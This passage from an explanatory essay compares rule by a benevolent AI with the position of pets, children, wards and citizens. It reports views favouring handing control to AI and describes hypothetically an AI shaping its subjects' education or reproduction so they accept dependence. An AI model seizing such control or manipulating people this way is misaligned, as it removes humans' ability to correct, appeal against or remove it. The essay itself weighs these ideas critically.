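Some moral views go further and accept AI rule for the sake of everyone it affects. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, argues for handing control to morally reflective AI. If AI systems have interests of their own, it is also hard to see why humans should rule them for ever. Sparrow himself finds a deep tension between their freedom and ours, because an AI that could never want to act against us wouldn't be free.

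Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they see the prospect as a threat and not a promise. An example might be a plague that only a superintelligence could stop.

People who accepted such a bargain would also be accepting it for their descendants, who might have no way out. If the AI had controlled those descendants' education or reproduction, their saying they were happy would be weak evidence that the bargain was acceptable. The AI could have shaped them to like their situation, much as Belyaev bred foxes to enjoy human company.

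### Children, wards and citizens

Defenders of benevolent AI might prefer to compare its rule to a family, a guardianship or a well-run state, where people, like pets, live under someone else's care.

| | Pet | Child | Adult ward | Citizen of a benevolent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | For life | Until adulthood | In the matters a court lists | Mutual, since the state needs its citizens |
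| Control over movement and reproduction | The owner's | The parents' at first, then the child's own | Sometimes the guardian's | Mostly the citizen's own |
| Say in the rules | None | Little at first, then a full vote | Can ask the court to change them | Varies, but usually some |
| Who can stop a bad keeper | Animal-welfare inspectors | Social workers and courts | The court | Courts, voters or a revolt |

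Children are the most appealing comparison, and the one Hinton chose. Parents have enormous power over small children, and few people object. But good parents use that power to make themselves unnecessary, and they answer to the law while they have it. An AI that acted like a good parent would prepare people to manage without it. It might teach them, improve their tools or even enhance their minds, and it would give up power as they grew more capable. If humanity could never catch up, it would remain dependent, which is closer to being a pet than a child.

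A ward is an adult for whom a court has appointed a guardian, usually because of illness or disability. The singer Britney Spears was a ward in California for 13 years, while her father and others controlled her money and much of her daily life. In 2021 she told the court that they wouldn't let her have a contraceptive device removed, and a few months later the judge ended the arrangement. Unlike a pet, she could appeal to someone more powerful than her guardians. Humanity would have nobody to appeal to, unless other AI systems or an independent part of the same system could act as the judge.

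Citizens of a benevolent state may accept a ruler who is much more powerful than they are. The Prince of Liechtenstein can veto any law, and 76% of voters chose in 2012 to let him keep that power. But the constitution also allows them to vote to abolish the monarchy, and the prince relies on the same roads, hospitals and banks as everyone else. If they voted him out, he would have no army to overrule them. People under an AI ruler would be in a similar position only if they could vote it out and then run the country without its help.
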